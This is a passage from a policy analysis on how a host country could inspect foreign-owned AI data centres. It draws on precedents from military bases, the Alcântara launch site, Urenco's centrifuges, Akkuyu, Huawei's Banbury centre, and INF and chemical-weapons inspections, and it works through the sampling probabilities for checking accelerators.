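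Outsiders can't easily test whether the present arrangement works better. As defence minister, Pyne (2019) told parliament in *Ministerial Statement* that relatively few people could be briefed on the most sensitive work. Parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties has recommended that it get on-site access to Pine Gap to help it judge whether the treaty serves the national interest. *Involvement in US strikes on Iran could make Australia a target* (Doherty and Jervis-Bardy, 2025) reported that ministers would not comment on whether Pine Gap had played a part in the American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

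Australia's staff at Pine Gap probably give its government good knowledge of what the site does, but that is weaker than oversight. An Australian shift director works under an American chief and helps to produce intelligence that Australia wants, whereas an inspector's job is to find breaches. Ball and colleagues add that taking part gives Australia some responsibility for what the base does, which may make its government less eager to report a problem.

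| Arrangement | Who may enter | Notice | Purpose | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal, state and local officials | Prior notice, or none in an emergency | Official duties | Higher authorities, a joint commission, then diplomats |
| Japan, after a spill | Officials whom the US commander admits | Request after the US reports the spill | Watching the clean-up and sampling | Joint Committee, then the two governments |
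| Japan, before land is returned | Officials, in normal cases | Request, with entry at most 150 working days before the return | Environmental and cultural surveys | Joint Committee, then the two governments |
| Guantanamo Bay | No Cuban official by right | None | None | No procedure in the lease |
| Pine Gap | Australian staff, except in the US cryptographic room | None for staff on shift | Running the facility | The two governments |

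### What carries over to a commercial data centre

The German access rule would suit a data centre with few changes, since it does not depend on soldiers or an alliance. Fire, electrical and environmental inspectors could enter the plant areas after giving notice, or immediately in an emergency. The treaty would need to mark the closed area on a map, because otherwise the home state could classify any room it liked and close the whole campus to inspectors.

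Okinawa's experience suggests adding a deadline for the home state's answer. The German agreement has a clause that could serve as a model, although it favours the visiting forces. When a foreign unit asks to train in Germany, the German authorities have 45 days to object, after which approval is automatic. A data-centre treaty could apply the same rule to the host's requests, so that an inspection would go ahead unless the home state refused it in time and gave reasons. Japan's access after a spill begins with an American report, but a company misusing its accelerators would be unlikely to report itself, so the host should also be able to request a visit on its own suspicion.

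The rules on criminal jurisdiction over base personnel don't suit data centres well. A home state can ask to try its own soldiers because it has military police in the host country and can use military courts there or at home, but a cloud company has no police or courts. If the host gave up jurisdiction over the company's engineers, a theft or an assault in the data hall might go unpunished, so the host has good reason to keep applying its ordinary criminal law to everyone on the site.

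Tax and customs exemptions for companies have a narrow military precedent. Article 72 of the German agreement gives them to American Express, Chase Manhattan Bank in Heidelberg and the Bank of Montreal, as long as they serve only the foreign forces and do work that German firms could not do without harming military needs. The banks must stay out of the German stock market, and German safety rules still apply to them. A company with other customers must clearly separate that business from its exempt work. An American firm that ran computers solely for US troops in Germany might therefore qualify if the German authorities agreed, but the exemptions would not cover any business it did renting accelerators to the public. The forces also generally may not use their bases to make money.

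Joint staffing depends more on an alliance than the other features do. The United States lets Australians into the operations room because it trusts them with the secrets there, and Australia accepts limited control because it receives intelligence and protection in return. Malaysia has no comparable bargain with Alibaba or China. The UAE has closer defence ties with the United States, but OpenAI would still have commercial reasons to keep Emirati officials away from its model weights.

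A more limited version might be acceptable. The host could place a few of its own officials in the control room, where they could see the customer list, the number of accelerators each customer was using and the operator's description of each job, but not the models. They would need to be on the host government's payroll and free to report to it without the operator's permission. Most local staff at a data centre are guards, electricians and maintenance workers, who have no reason to know what the machines are computing.

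## How have hosts supervised foreign technology they were not allowed to examine?

Few AI companies would let a host government's officials share their control room, as Australians do at Pine Gap. Civilian industries have other ways to protect foreign technology while the host regulates it. Brazil agreed not to examine American rockets but kept the power to license their launches. The United States licenses a uranium plant whose centrifuges come from a European supplier as closed units. Turkey regulates a nuclear power station that a Russian company owns. Britain had the Chinese company Huawei give security-vetted staff at a laboratory access to its source code.

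### American rockets at Alcântara

Brazil wants to sell launches from Alcântara, a space centre on its northern coast where rockets need less fuel because it is close to the equator. It can sell few of them without American consent. US law controlled about 80% of international launches in 2001, according to *The Discussion in the Brazilian National Congress of the Brazil-USA Agreement* (Monserrat Filho and Leister, 2001). The US government generally wants a technology safeguards agreement before it licenses exports to a foreign launch site. In this treaty, the host promises to stop its own people from studying or copying the equipment. Brazil's agreement dates from March 2019, and its full text is in the Diário do Senado Federal's *Acordo entre o Governo da República Federativa do Brasil e o Governo* (2019).

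An American company that wants to bring a rocket to Brazil's Alcântara launch site first writes a technology control plan in consultation with its Brazilian partner. Agencies of both governments must approve the plan before the rocket arrives. The parts travel in sealed containers with a written statement of their contents. If Brazil asks to see inside, Americans open the containers in front of Brazilian officials, who may look at the contents but may not photograph, copy or technically examine them.

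The Americans then move the rocket into a restricted area that the two governments have marked out together. Only people the United States has authorised may enter, with badges it issues. US officials may inspect the equipment at any time without notice and watch it through closed-circuit cameras. Brazilians may be present during assembly only if Americans accompany them or the US government has authorised them, and only the American side may fuel and test the rocket. Brazil also designates controlled areas, where its own staff and other governments' staff can work while Americans watch their own equipment. Brazil alone controls access to the rest of the base.

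The American side must normally tell Brazil whom it has authorised to enter a restricted area. If Brazil objects, the treaty provides only for consultations, although the Wilson Center describes Brazil as having a veto over these people.

Brazil's police and fire services may enter the restricted areas when their legal duties require it. The two governments must agree in advance how to protect the technology during these visits. This right of entry is broader than the emergency clause in Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, because some police duties, such as investigating a theft, involve no emergency.

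Brazil's licences give it more power than its rights of entry do. If it concludes that someone may have broken the agreement or a control plan, it can suspend or revoke the licences for that launch, as long as it promptly tells the United States why. Brazil doesn't have to prove the breach first, whereas Luxembourg would have to prove one to an arbitration tribunal. The United States has the same power over its own licences. When it revokes one, Brazil must not object and must help return the equipment.

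The treaty does less to keep Brazil informed. The United States must allow its companies to tell Brazil about radioactive or harmful substances on board, and about a satellite's basic orbit and general functions, but the treaty does not require the companies to disclose this information. Brazil could still insist on it before licensing a launch, because the treaty preserves its authority over licences.

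No tribunal hears disputes about the agreement. The two governments settle them through diplomatic channels, and either can leave on one year's notice.

#### Why the first agreement failed

The two countries had signed an earlier version in April 2000, but Brazil's Congress never approved it. In August 2001 Waldir Pires, an opposition member, presented a report to the foreign affairs committee that recommended rejection. His general complaint was that almost all the obligations fell on Brazil, which had already promised in other agreements not to spread missile technology. He argued that further promises to the United States made sense only if Washington expected Brazil to break the existing ones.

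The government answered that the imbalance arose because few countries had advanced space technology to protect, not because of the treaty. It also argued that the closed areas would be small and temporary. The area might be part of a room for a sensor, a clean room for a satellite, or a shed for a rocket. Brazil would have at least ten opportunities during each launch to stop something it objected to.

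The opposition had a better case on the containers. Under the 2000 text, they "shall not be opened for inspection" in Brazil, so Brazil had to rely on an American list of their contents. Pires warned that the United States could launch satellites to spy on Brazil's friends. The government replied that Brazilian officials would check the cargo inside the space centre under a customs instruction of March 2001. But a domestic instruction could not override a treaty, and the treaty's wording supported Pires.

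Another clause barred Brazil from spending its launch income on rockets or unmanned aircraft. Pires took this as proof that the agreement's real aim was to stop Brazil's own satellite launcher. The science minister, Ronaldo Sardenberg, said the federal budget would fund the launcher anyway. If he was right, the clause cost Brazil nothing. But because it protected no American technology, it made the agreement much harder to defend as a measure against copying.

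Monserrat Filho and Leister concluded that Congress had no fundamental reason to reject the text. According to the Ministério da Defesa's *Acordo de Salvaguardas Tecnológicas*, Congress nonetheless amended it in 2002 and then let it stall, and it went back to the executive in 2016.

#### What changed in 2019

Bojikian, Mariano and Thomaz (2022), in *O Acordo de Alcântara e o desenvolvimentismo*, set the disputed clauses of the two agreements side by side. The main differences are these:

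| Subject | 2000 text | 2019 text |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed containers | Stay closed in Brazil | Americans open them at Brazil's request, with Brazilian officials present |
| Badges for closed areas | American side alone issues them | American side issues them after consulting Brazil |
| Brazil's launch income | Not for any rocket or unmanned aircraft programme | Available for the space programme, but not for large missile-capable systems |
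| Debris from a failed launch | Brazil returns it without study or photographs | The same, unless both governments agree otherwise, particularly for health, safety or the environment |
| Licensing | Protects US authority over export licences | Protects both governments' authority over their licences |

A critic interviewed by Brasil de Fato (2019) called the new agreement almost a copy-and-paste of the old one. That is a fair description of its purpose and much of its wording, and the United States keeps nearly the same control over the restricted areas. But the container rule now lets Brazil compare the cargo with the declaration. The income rule is also looser, though it still bars spending on large rockets that could serve as missiles, a class that includes satellite launchers.

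Brazil's politics had also changed, so the new wording doesn't fully explain why the agreement was approved. The Instituto Socioambiental's *Câmara aprova acordo para uso da Base de Alcântara (MA)* (2019) reports that the lower house approved the agreement by 329 votes to 86 in October 2019 and rejected every opposition amendment. Any change would have meant renegotiating with Washington. The agreement took effect that December.

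The container rule would work well for a data centre. The operator's staff could open each crate of servers while a customs officer checked the accelerators against the declaration, without taking anything apart. The restricted areas are a worse model because a server hall would stay closed for years. At Alcântara the host closes a shed only for the length of a launch campaign, since the foreign equipment leaves after the launch.

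### European centrifuges in New Mexico

The United States is the host at a plant in Eunice, New Mexico, owned by Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need between 3% and 5%. Urenco turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which push the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates the gas only slightly, so the plant connects many of them in a chain called a cascade.

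The same technique can produce uranium for bombs, so the European governments guard the centrifuge design closely. In April 1990, before Urenco had a plant in the United States, they signed an agreement to protect the information they were sending there, published by the UK government as *Agreement between the Three Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1990). The main agreement, often called the Treaty of Washington, followed in July 1992 and took effect in February 1995, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank (*Agreement between the three Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands*, 1992). Under these arrangements the plant receives its centrifuges as closed units and can run them without learning how to make them. The supplier, Enrichment Technology, has its own assembly building on the site.

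The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the plant for safety, and it can do most of this work without looking inside the centrifuges. The main dangers are a leak of the uranium gas, which forms a toxic acid in moist air, and an accidental chain reaction if too much enriched uranium collects in one place. Both depend on the amount of uranium, how enriched it is, and the state of the pipes and cylinders, so the NRC can judge them without knowing the rotor's design.

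The plant's output can also be checked from outside, because uranium does not disappear. If *F* is the mass of uranium fed in, *P* the enriched product and *W* the waste, then

*F* = *P* + *W*

and the uranium-235 must balance too:

*F* × *x*<sub>F</sub> = *P* × *x*<sub>P</sub> + *W* × *x*<sub>W</sub>

where each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. To make 1 kilogram at 5% from natural uranium (0.711%), leaving waste at 0.2%, the plant must feed in about 9.4 kilograms and will have about 8.4 kilograms of waste. An inspector with scales and an instrument that measures enrichment can check those figures. If the books show much more uranium going in than coming out, some has leaked, stayed in the pipes or gone somewhere else. International inspectors of enrichment plants also rely on this kind of accounting.

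The NRC approves Urenco's new cascades one at a time. According to the WISE Uranium Project, which tracks the industry, Urenco asked on 9 May 2025 to feed uranium into a new cascade, and the NRC agreed four days later. The next cascade needed its own approval, which took from 28 August to 22 September.

Urenco also needed a licence amendment before it could enrich uranium to just under 10%. The American Nuclear Society's *Urenco USA gets OK to enrich uranium up to 10 percent* reports that the preparations took more than 100,000 hours of work and added over 30 safety items. Stricter security rules apply above 10%. The regulator can set a threshold there because enrichment is a single number it can measure.

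American officials can still enter the building that houses the closed units. Urenco (2024) reported that NRC commissioner Annie Caputo toured the centrifuge halls, control room and assembly building in September 2024. The host also helps keep the technology secret. In May 2026 the NRC scheduled a closed meeting with the company about information security during a proposed upgrade of the plant's classified facilities.

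The European governments have also kept an interest in the site. The NRC's *Invitation to Visit the Urenco, USA Enrichment Facility* asked German officials to visit in March 2025 to see work restarting in the assembly building. It presented the visit as part of the American commitment to the 1992 treaty. In effect, the host was showing the supplier's side how the protected technology was being handled in the United States.

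The United States is an unusually well-equipped host. It has its own nuclear weapons, centrifuge experts and rules for classified information, and its European partners are also military allies. A country with none of these advantages could copy the licensing procedure but would find it harder to know which measurements to ask for.

### A Russian-owned power station in Turkey

Russia controls the Akkuyu nuclear plant, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, through ownership. Under an agreement the two governments signed in May 2010, a company controlled by Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, is to build, own and operate four reactors with a combined capacity of 4,800 megawatts. Russian shareholders must keep at least 51% of the company. Turkey promised to buy part of the electricity for 15 years at 12.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

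Russian ownership did not exempt the plant from Turkish nuclear law. The company needs Turkish licences to build and run the reactors, and Turkey's regulator can inspect the work. An applicant for a construction licence must submit a safety analysis that explains, for example, how the reactor would stay cool if the pumps lost power. The regulator therefore sees the parts of the design that affect safety. Rosatom keeps the commercial rights, because being allowed to read the design does not give Turkey the right to copy it.

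Turkey could not have regulated these reactors by their output alone, because a reactor with a weakness in its emergency cooling can deliver all the promised electricity until that cooling fails. The regulator therefore has to examine the design, the concrete and the welds. At a centrifuge plant, by contrast, the host can learn most of what it needs to know by measuring the uranium.

Access to the design is useful only to a regulator that understands it. Turkey had never run a nuclear power station, and Rosatom had far more experience of its own reactors than any Turkish official. The regulator's task was easier because the design followed an existing Russian plant, Novovoronezh II, rather than one that had never been built.

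A safety regulator also has little say in commercial disputes. In July 2022 the project company dismissed its main Turkish contractor, IC İçtaş, and the two sides resolved the dispute that September, after the Turkish and Russian presidents had taken it up. The regulator can withhold or suspend a licence, but doing so would also hurt Turkey, which planned to get about a tenth of its electricity from the plant. A host whose hospitals and ministries depended on a foreign AI site would face a similar problem if it ordered a shutdown.

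### Huawei's laboratory in Banbury

Britain went further than Turkey and set out to examine the foreign technology line by line. Huawei supplied equipment for British phone and broadband networks, and the government worried that faults or hidden functions in the equipment could let outsiders disrupt the networks or spy on users. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under arrangements with the government.

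Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, but the government vetted them. All staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain's intelligence services require, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it, usually for about six months. By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). One recruit failed the vetting that year and had to leave.

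Britain set up the oversight board in 2014 because the centre's employees might go easy on Huawei, which paid them. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. The board had the accountants Ernst & Young audit the centre's independence every year. The 2018 audit found only one minor problem, which concerned whether information and equipment arrived within the agreed times. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in Huawei's products that year, which supports the auditors' finding that it was largely independent.

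#### Why the board gave only limited assurance

In 2016 the Oversight Board of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) was still satisfied that the centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security (*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report*, 2016). Two years later it could give "only limited assurance" (*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, 2018). In 2019 it kept that verdict and found that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems.

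One reason was that the centre read source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, while the networks ran binaries, which machines produce from source code in a process called a build. To show that a binary came from the source code it had examined, the centre had to build the code itself and get an equivalent result.

Huawei's build process made it almost impossible for the centre's staff to tell whether the source code they read matched the software running on equipment such as phone masts. Its build computers contained leftover code from earlier builds. Some of its tools were out of support, and some could produce different results from the same source code. By early 2019 the centre had achieved a repeatable build for one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British network could install that version.

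Poor code quality was another reason. The centre compared successive major versions of the software for a mobile base station and found that the later one, which was meant to include all of Huawei's improvements, still had many major defects. Later versions of products also contained some serious vulnerabilities that the centre had already reported. Huawei proposed to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board saw only a budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified.

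The board gave limited assurance rather than none because the centre's work had given people in Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects. In an extreme case, the NCSC could have told Huawei how to repair the equipment already in use. The board was less confident about new products, which the centre had not yet examined.

The 2019 report did not confirm that Huawei's equipment had no "backdoors" (hidden ways in), although the company's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, argued that it did (Huawei, 2019). The NCSC wrote that it did not believe the defects it had found resulted from Chinese state interference. But the centre could not match the source code to the running software, so it could not rule out a hidden function in the equipment.

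The board could only advise, and the decision lay with ministers. In July 2020 they ordered phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. New US sanctions had cut the company off from the chips it had been using, and the NCSC expected the replacements to be much harder to check. A third country's export rules thus helped end a host's scheme for supervising a foreign supplier.

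### How far this works for AI workloads

The hosts did best where they could measure what mattered separately from the secret they had agreed to protect.

| Project | What was closed | What the host could check | What happened in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcântara | Rocket and satellite design, and the areas around them | Control plans, declared cargo and licences | Diplomatic talks, or the host suspends a licence |
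| Urenco USA | The inside of the centrifuges | Uranium, safety systems and the state of the plant | The regulator decides on safety through the licence |
| Akkuyu | Rosatom's design, to copying but not to safety review | Design, construction and operation | The regulator decides on safety; companies and governments settle the rest |
| Huawei centre | In principle nothing; in practice, what the networks were running | Source code and test equipment | The board advises and ministers decide |

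The host can easily check an AI data centre's effects on its neighbours without seeing a model or a chip design. It can meter the electricity and water, measure the noise and inspect the plant areas. Most of Urenco's licensing approach would also work for data centres. For example, the host could require the operator to get approval before switching on each new hall.

The data centre's main output, a trained model, is harder to check than uranium. A missing cylinder of uranium shows up as a shortfall in the accounts, but a model is a file, and the operator can send a copy abroad over a network while the original stays in place.

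Accounting for computing time offers a partial substitute, because an accelerator can do only so much work in an hour. A site with 10,000 accelerators has 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. If the listed jobs account for 5 million, the operator has to explain the other 2.2 million as idle time, repairs or unlisted work. This could reveal a large undeclared training run, but not a false description of a declared one, since a weather-forecasting model and a weapons-design model might use the same number of hours.

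The host might also test the finished model by asking it questions, much as an inspector samples enriched uranium. It could learn whether the model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen without needing the weights. But the test would be less conclusive than a sample from a well-mixed cylinder of uranium, because a model that refuses a thousand dangerous requests may answer the next one. The operator could also present one model for testing and run another. The Huawei centre failed to solve this problem, and a host would need technical proof, such as attestation, that the model it tested is the one in use.

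When a data centre answers customers' requests, the output itself can be secret. A regulator can measure enriched uranium without learning how the centrifuge works, but to see what a model is doing for a law firm or an army, it would have to read their messages. The host could instead check who the customers are and how much computing each one uses, but it would learn little about what they use it for.

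Alcântara's licences would suit large training runs better than everyday use. Such runs are few and expensive, and companies plan them months ahead. The host could license each run based on its declared purpose, size and customer, and suspend the licence if it concluded that the operator might have broken the terms. It could not license millions of daily requests one by one, so it would have to license the customer or the service instead.

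## Could outside inspectors enter in the host's place, and what would they check?

A host that has promised to keep its own officials out of a foreign data centre can still ask for outside inspectors to enter. They might come from an international body, a third country or an auditing firm that both sides trust. States have accepted outside inspectors at missile bases, chemical works and uranium plants, under rules that also protected secrets. At an AI data centre, inspectors could check the building and the accelerators with existing methods. Confirming what the accelerators are computing is much harder, and most proposed methods for doing so are unfinished.

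### Soviet inspectors at American bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each could inspect the other's bases, but many of the American missiles were in Western European countries that were not parties to the treaty. Three days after the treaty was signed, Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom promised in a separate agreement with the United States to admit Soviet inspectors (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, 1991).

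To send inspectors to Britain, the Soviet Union notified the United States, which immediately gave Britain the inspectors' names, flight plan and arrival time. Britain then had 90 minutes to approve the flight. The team landed at RAF Greenham Common, an air base west of London. At least an hour before the team left for a site, the United States told Britain which site the Soviet Union had chosen. Britain had to help the team get there within nine hours of that choice. The inspection could last 24 hours and be extended by up to eight hours.

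Britain could not refuse a visit, but it kept some control over how it was conducted. It could object in advance to an inspector who had committed a crime in Britain or the United States, or whom either country had expelled. It could examine the team's equipment alongside the Americans and impound anything unrelated to the inspection. It could choose the route, nominate escorts and have an inspector who broke the rules removed from the list. Afterwards it could ask the Americans for a briefing. The inspectors had much the same personal immunity as diplomats, but Britain otherwise kept its authority to enforce its laws.

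Soviet officials could not work on British soil with American consent alone, so Britain also made an agreement directly with the Soviet Union. In letters of 21 December 1987, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1991), Britain granted the inspection rights and the Soviet Union promised in return to follow the inspection rules strictly. David Mellor, a Foreign Office minister, told parliament that the separate agreements would "safeguard our sovereignty and security", according to Hansard, the official record.

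By November 1990 Soviet teams had carried out eight inspections during five visits to Britain, each lasting three or four days (Hansard, 1990). The government had promised that British escorts would stay with the teams throughout (Hansard, 1988). By June 1991 the exercise had cost the Ministry of Defence less than £40,000 beyond its normal spending (Hansard, 1991).

The INF inspectors had a fairly simple task, since they were checking whether a base had missiles and launchers, which are large. The United States also commanded the bases and could order everyone there to cooperate. A home government may have no such power over a private company's data hall, so a treaty for AI sites would need to put duties to cooperate into the operator's licence or domestic law. The host would also need more rights than Britain had under the INF arrangements. Only the Soviet Union could start an inspection,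 and Britain could not request one and had no right to the inspectors' own report.

### Host states under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has permanent rules for inspecting one state's facilities on another's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The OPCW's *Verification Annex* defines the "Host State" as the state on whose territory another party to the convention has "facilities or areas" subject to inspection. If the American army kept such a facility in Germany, the United States would be the inspected state and Germany the host.

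The inspected state negotiates access and answers the inspectors' questions. The host must let the team into the country immediately, help it reach the site within 12 hours of landing and provide the support it needs. The OPCW notifies both states at the same time. Both can reject a proposed inspector when they receive the OPCW's list, but neither can remove someone from the team after learning of a particular visit. After a routine inspection, the OPCW sends its report to the inspected state, and the annex does not entitle the host to a copy. A data centre treaty that copied these rules would oblige the host to help the inspectors enter without entitling it to learn what they found. Adding the briefing from the INF agreement would partly solve this.

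These host rules cover another *state's* facilities. A chemical plant in Malaysia owned by a Chinese company would not naturally count as China's, so Malaysia would be the inspected state and would have to provide access itself. Under an AI treaty with the same wording, Malaysia would be responsible for Alibaba's data centres in Johor and would need a domestic law allowing it to bring inspectors in. The host rules would apply only if the Chinese government ran the site.

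The convention also covers places on a member's territory that are controlled by a home state that hasn't joined the convention. The member must take "all necessary measures" to get the inspectors in. If it fails, it must show that it took those measures.

Any member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place under another member's jurisdiction or control where it suspects a breach. On that wording, a host could have OPCW inspectors sent into a fellow member's facility on the host's own soil. The host's nationals could not join the team, but the host could name an observer, who would see as much of the site as the inspected state allowed. This is the closest existing rule to outside inspection in the host's place. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a request amounts to a public accusation.

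#### Managed access

Challenge inspections use managed access, a procedure in which the two sides agree on limits that protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. It can dispute the boundary of the site, but it must grant access within 108 hours of the landing. Until then, it must record the vehicles that leave. Once the team reaches the boundary, it can photograph, log and inspect those vehicles itself, but it cannot inspect people or their private cars.

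Inside, the inspected state may remove papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict chemical analysis to checking for certain listed substances. It can also limit the inspectors to a given number of buildings, which they choose at random. If the state covers something, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the item is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

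Most of these measures would work in a data centre. For example, an operator could turn off the screens in its control room, and inspectors could choose 20 rows of racks out of 200. The timetable would work less well, because traces of a chemical can stay in pipes and drains for a long time, but an operator can stop a computing job and delete the files in far less than 108 hours. Watching the gate would also do little to stop data from leaving through a fibre-optic cable.

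### Unannounced visits to centrifuge halls

Inspectors of uranium enrichment plants had to check how operators used their machines without learning how the machines were designed. Between 1980 and 1983, Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany worked on this problem in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Inspectors sometimes had to enter the halls where the machines ran, because the uranium accounts could still balance if the operator secretly brought in extra uranium to make bomb material.

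The project settled on "limited frequency unannounced access", under which an inspector at the plant can ask to enter a centrifuge hall and the operator has to open it within two hours. Inspectors can do this only a limited number of times a year, typically between four and twelve. The inspector looks for changes in the pipework, without opening the centrifuges, and can measure radiation from the pipes to estimate how enriched the gas inside is.

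Two hours' notice gives the operator enough time to cover sensitive equipment, but not enough to reconnect the pipes and remove the signs of bomb-grade production. In general, notice should be longer than the operator needs to hide its legitimate secrets and shorter than it needs to hide a violation. At a data centre, such a period exists for hardware but hardly exists for software, because deleting a file can take less time than covering a screen.

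The IAEA later published *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, on how to take inspection into account when planning a plant. The builders of a new AI campus could likewise set aside an inspection route and camera positions before installing the server racks, which would be cheaper than rearranging a data hall already in use.

### The steps of a data centre inspection

AI has no equivalent of the OPCW, but researchers have worked out what inspectors could do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, along with their precedents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon different methods could be ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)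 examines how to combine verification methods.

All three papers are mainly about governments checking each other, and the last two assume that a government may go to great lengths to cheat. A host checking a foreign company may face a less determined opponent, so methods that would fail against a superpower could still be useful. But the company's home state might help it deceive the inspectors, and then the host would also face a determined government.

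| Step | What it establishes | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What the operator claims to have and to do | Size of the site, suppliers, perhaps customers | Under a year for a chip registry |
| Entry | That inspectors can arrive before much changes | Guards' routines | Usable once the states agree |
| Floor plan | Where accelerators could be | Layout, cooling and cabling | Usable now |
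| Counting and identifying | Whether the declared accelerators are there | Exact chip types and numbers | By hand now; electronic proof needs better security |
| Seals and cameras | Whether hardware has moved since the last visit | Maintenance and staff movements | Usable now |
| Records | Who used the machines, according to the operator | Customers, prices, projects | Usable now, but open to forgery |
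| Workload | What the machines actually computed | Possibly model weights, data and code | Mostly unfinished |

#### Declaration, entry and floor plan

The operator first sends the inspectorate a plan of the building and a list of its accelerators, with the type, serial number and position of each. The table's estimate for a chip registry comes from Scher and Thiergart, who rate the registry's feasibility as high. They note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. A single host has an easier task, because it can make the declaration a condition of connecting a new hall to the grid.

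The inspectors then arrive at short notice and present their equipment. The OPCW's rules for this stage would transfer well to AI sites. Its inspectors bring only approved instruments, which the inspected state may check on arrival. Staff of the site or the inspected state take any photographs the inspectors ask for, and each side keeps a copy. Similar rules would keep inspectors' phones and storage drives out of the data halls.

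Next the team walks through the building with the plan. It looks for rooms missing from the plan, racks behind locked doors, and power and network cables that lead somewhere unexplained. This is the main way to find accelerators that the operator never declared, since checking the declared list would not reveal them. The team could use electricity readings and other evidence from outside the halls to decide where to look.

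#### Counting and identifying accelerators

American officials already compare serial numbers with shipping papers during end-use checks. This is slow at a large AI site because the accelerators sit inside servers, often eight to a machine, and reading an accelerator's printed serial number may mean opening the server and interrupting a customer's job.

An inspector could instead read a server's serial numbers electronically, but an operator who controls the software could make it return false ones. A better method is attestation, in which the chip signs its response with a secret key built into it. According to Scher and Thiergart, some chips, including the H100, have such a key, but it is unclear how well it would withstand an attack by a capable state. Anyone who extracted the key could make another machine impersonate the chip. Inspectors could use attestation for most of the stock and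 open a few servers to check the electronic responses.

### How many accelerators would they need to check?

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could check a random sample of the declared AI chips instead of every one. The sample size can be calculated with elementary probability.

Suppose the operator has declared *N* = 40,000 accelerators. *D* of them are mismatches, meaning that the accelerator is missing or is not the one on the list. If inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one mismatch is

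*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The fraction is the chance that every accelerator in the sample is in order. When the sample is small compared with the stock, a simpler formula gives almost the same result:

*P* ≈ 1 − (1 − *D*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 400 of the accelerators (1%) are mismatches, each check has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 300 checks all find nothing wrong is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch.

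| Mismatches | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (0.1%) | 10% | 26% | 64% | 96% |
| 400 (1%) | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2,000 (5%) | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The result depends mostly on the share of mismatches and hardly on the size of the site. The same 300 checks would do about as well at a campus ten times larger if 1% of its accelerators were mismatches. At five minutes a check, three teams could finish all 300 in a little over eight hours, well within the 24 hours of an INF inspection. About 160 checks would give a 95% chance of detecting that 760 H100s were missing, roughly the number set as the threshold in the US rule of November 2026.

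These figures assume that the inspectors choose the sample themselves, that the operator learns of their choice too late to repair the mismatches, and that no check passes a wrong accelerator. If the operator's forgeries fooled the inspectors half the time, 300 checks would have about a 78% chance of finding a 1% mismatch, instead of 95%.

An operator who diverts 400 accelerators will probably remove 50 whole servers with eight accelerators each. Inspectors are therefore much more likely to detect the diversion by checking one accelerator in each of 300 servers than by checking all eight in each of 38 servers, which takes about the same number of checks. Opening only 38 of the 5,000 servers might save time, but it would give inspectors only a 32% chance of picking one of the missing 50.

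One mismatch justifies questions but does not prove a breach. Accelerators fail and technicians replace them, sometimes before anyone updates the list. The inspectorate would need to agree with the operator on a deadline for reporting replacements. It would then need to treat any replacement not reported by the deadline as a breach of the reporting rule, even if nothing worse had happened.

### Seals, cameras and records

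A count is accurate only for the day of the visit. To keep it valid, inspectors can install cameras at the exits and put seals on servers or rack doors. Each seal has a unique identifier and shows damage if somebody opens it. The IAEA does this with nuclear material, and Wasil and colleagues regard its seals as the closest precedent for inspecting computer hardware.

Uranium cylinders can stay sealed for months, but data centre technicians replace faulty parts all the time, so a seal on every server would soon leave inspectors with hundreds of innocently broken seals to investigate. It would be more practical to seal the doors of the less busy areas, film the loading bay and keep every removed accelerator in a locked store until the next visit. The cameras would have to face the doors rather than the screens, and the operator could reasonably ask to see the footage.

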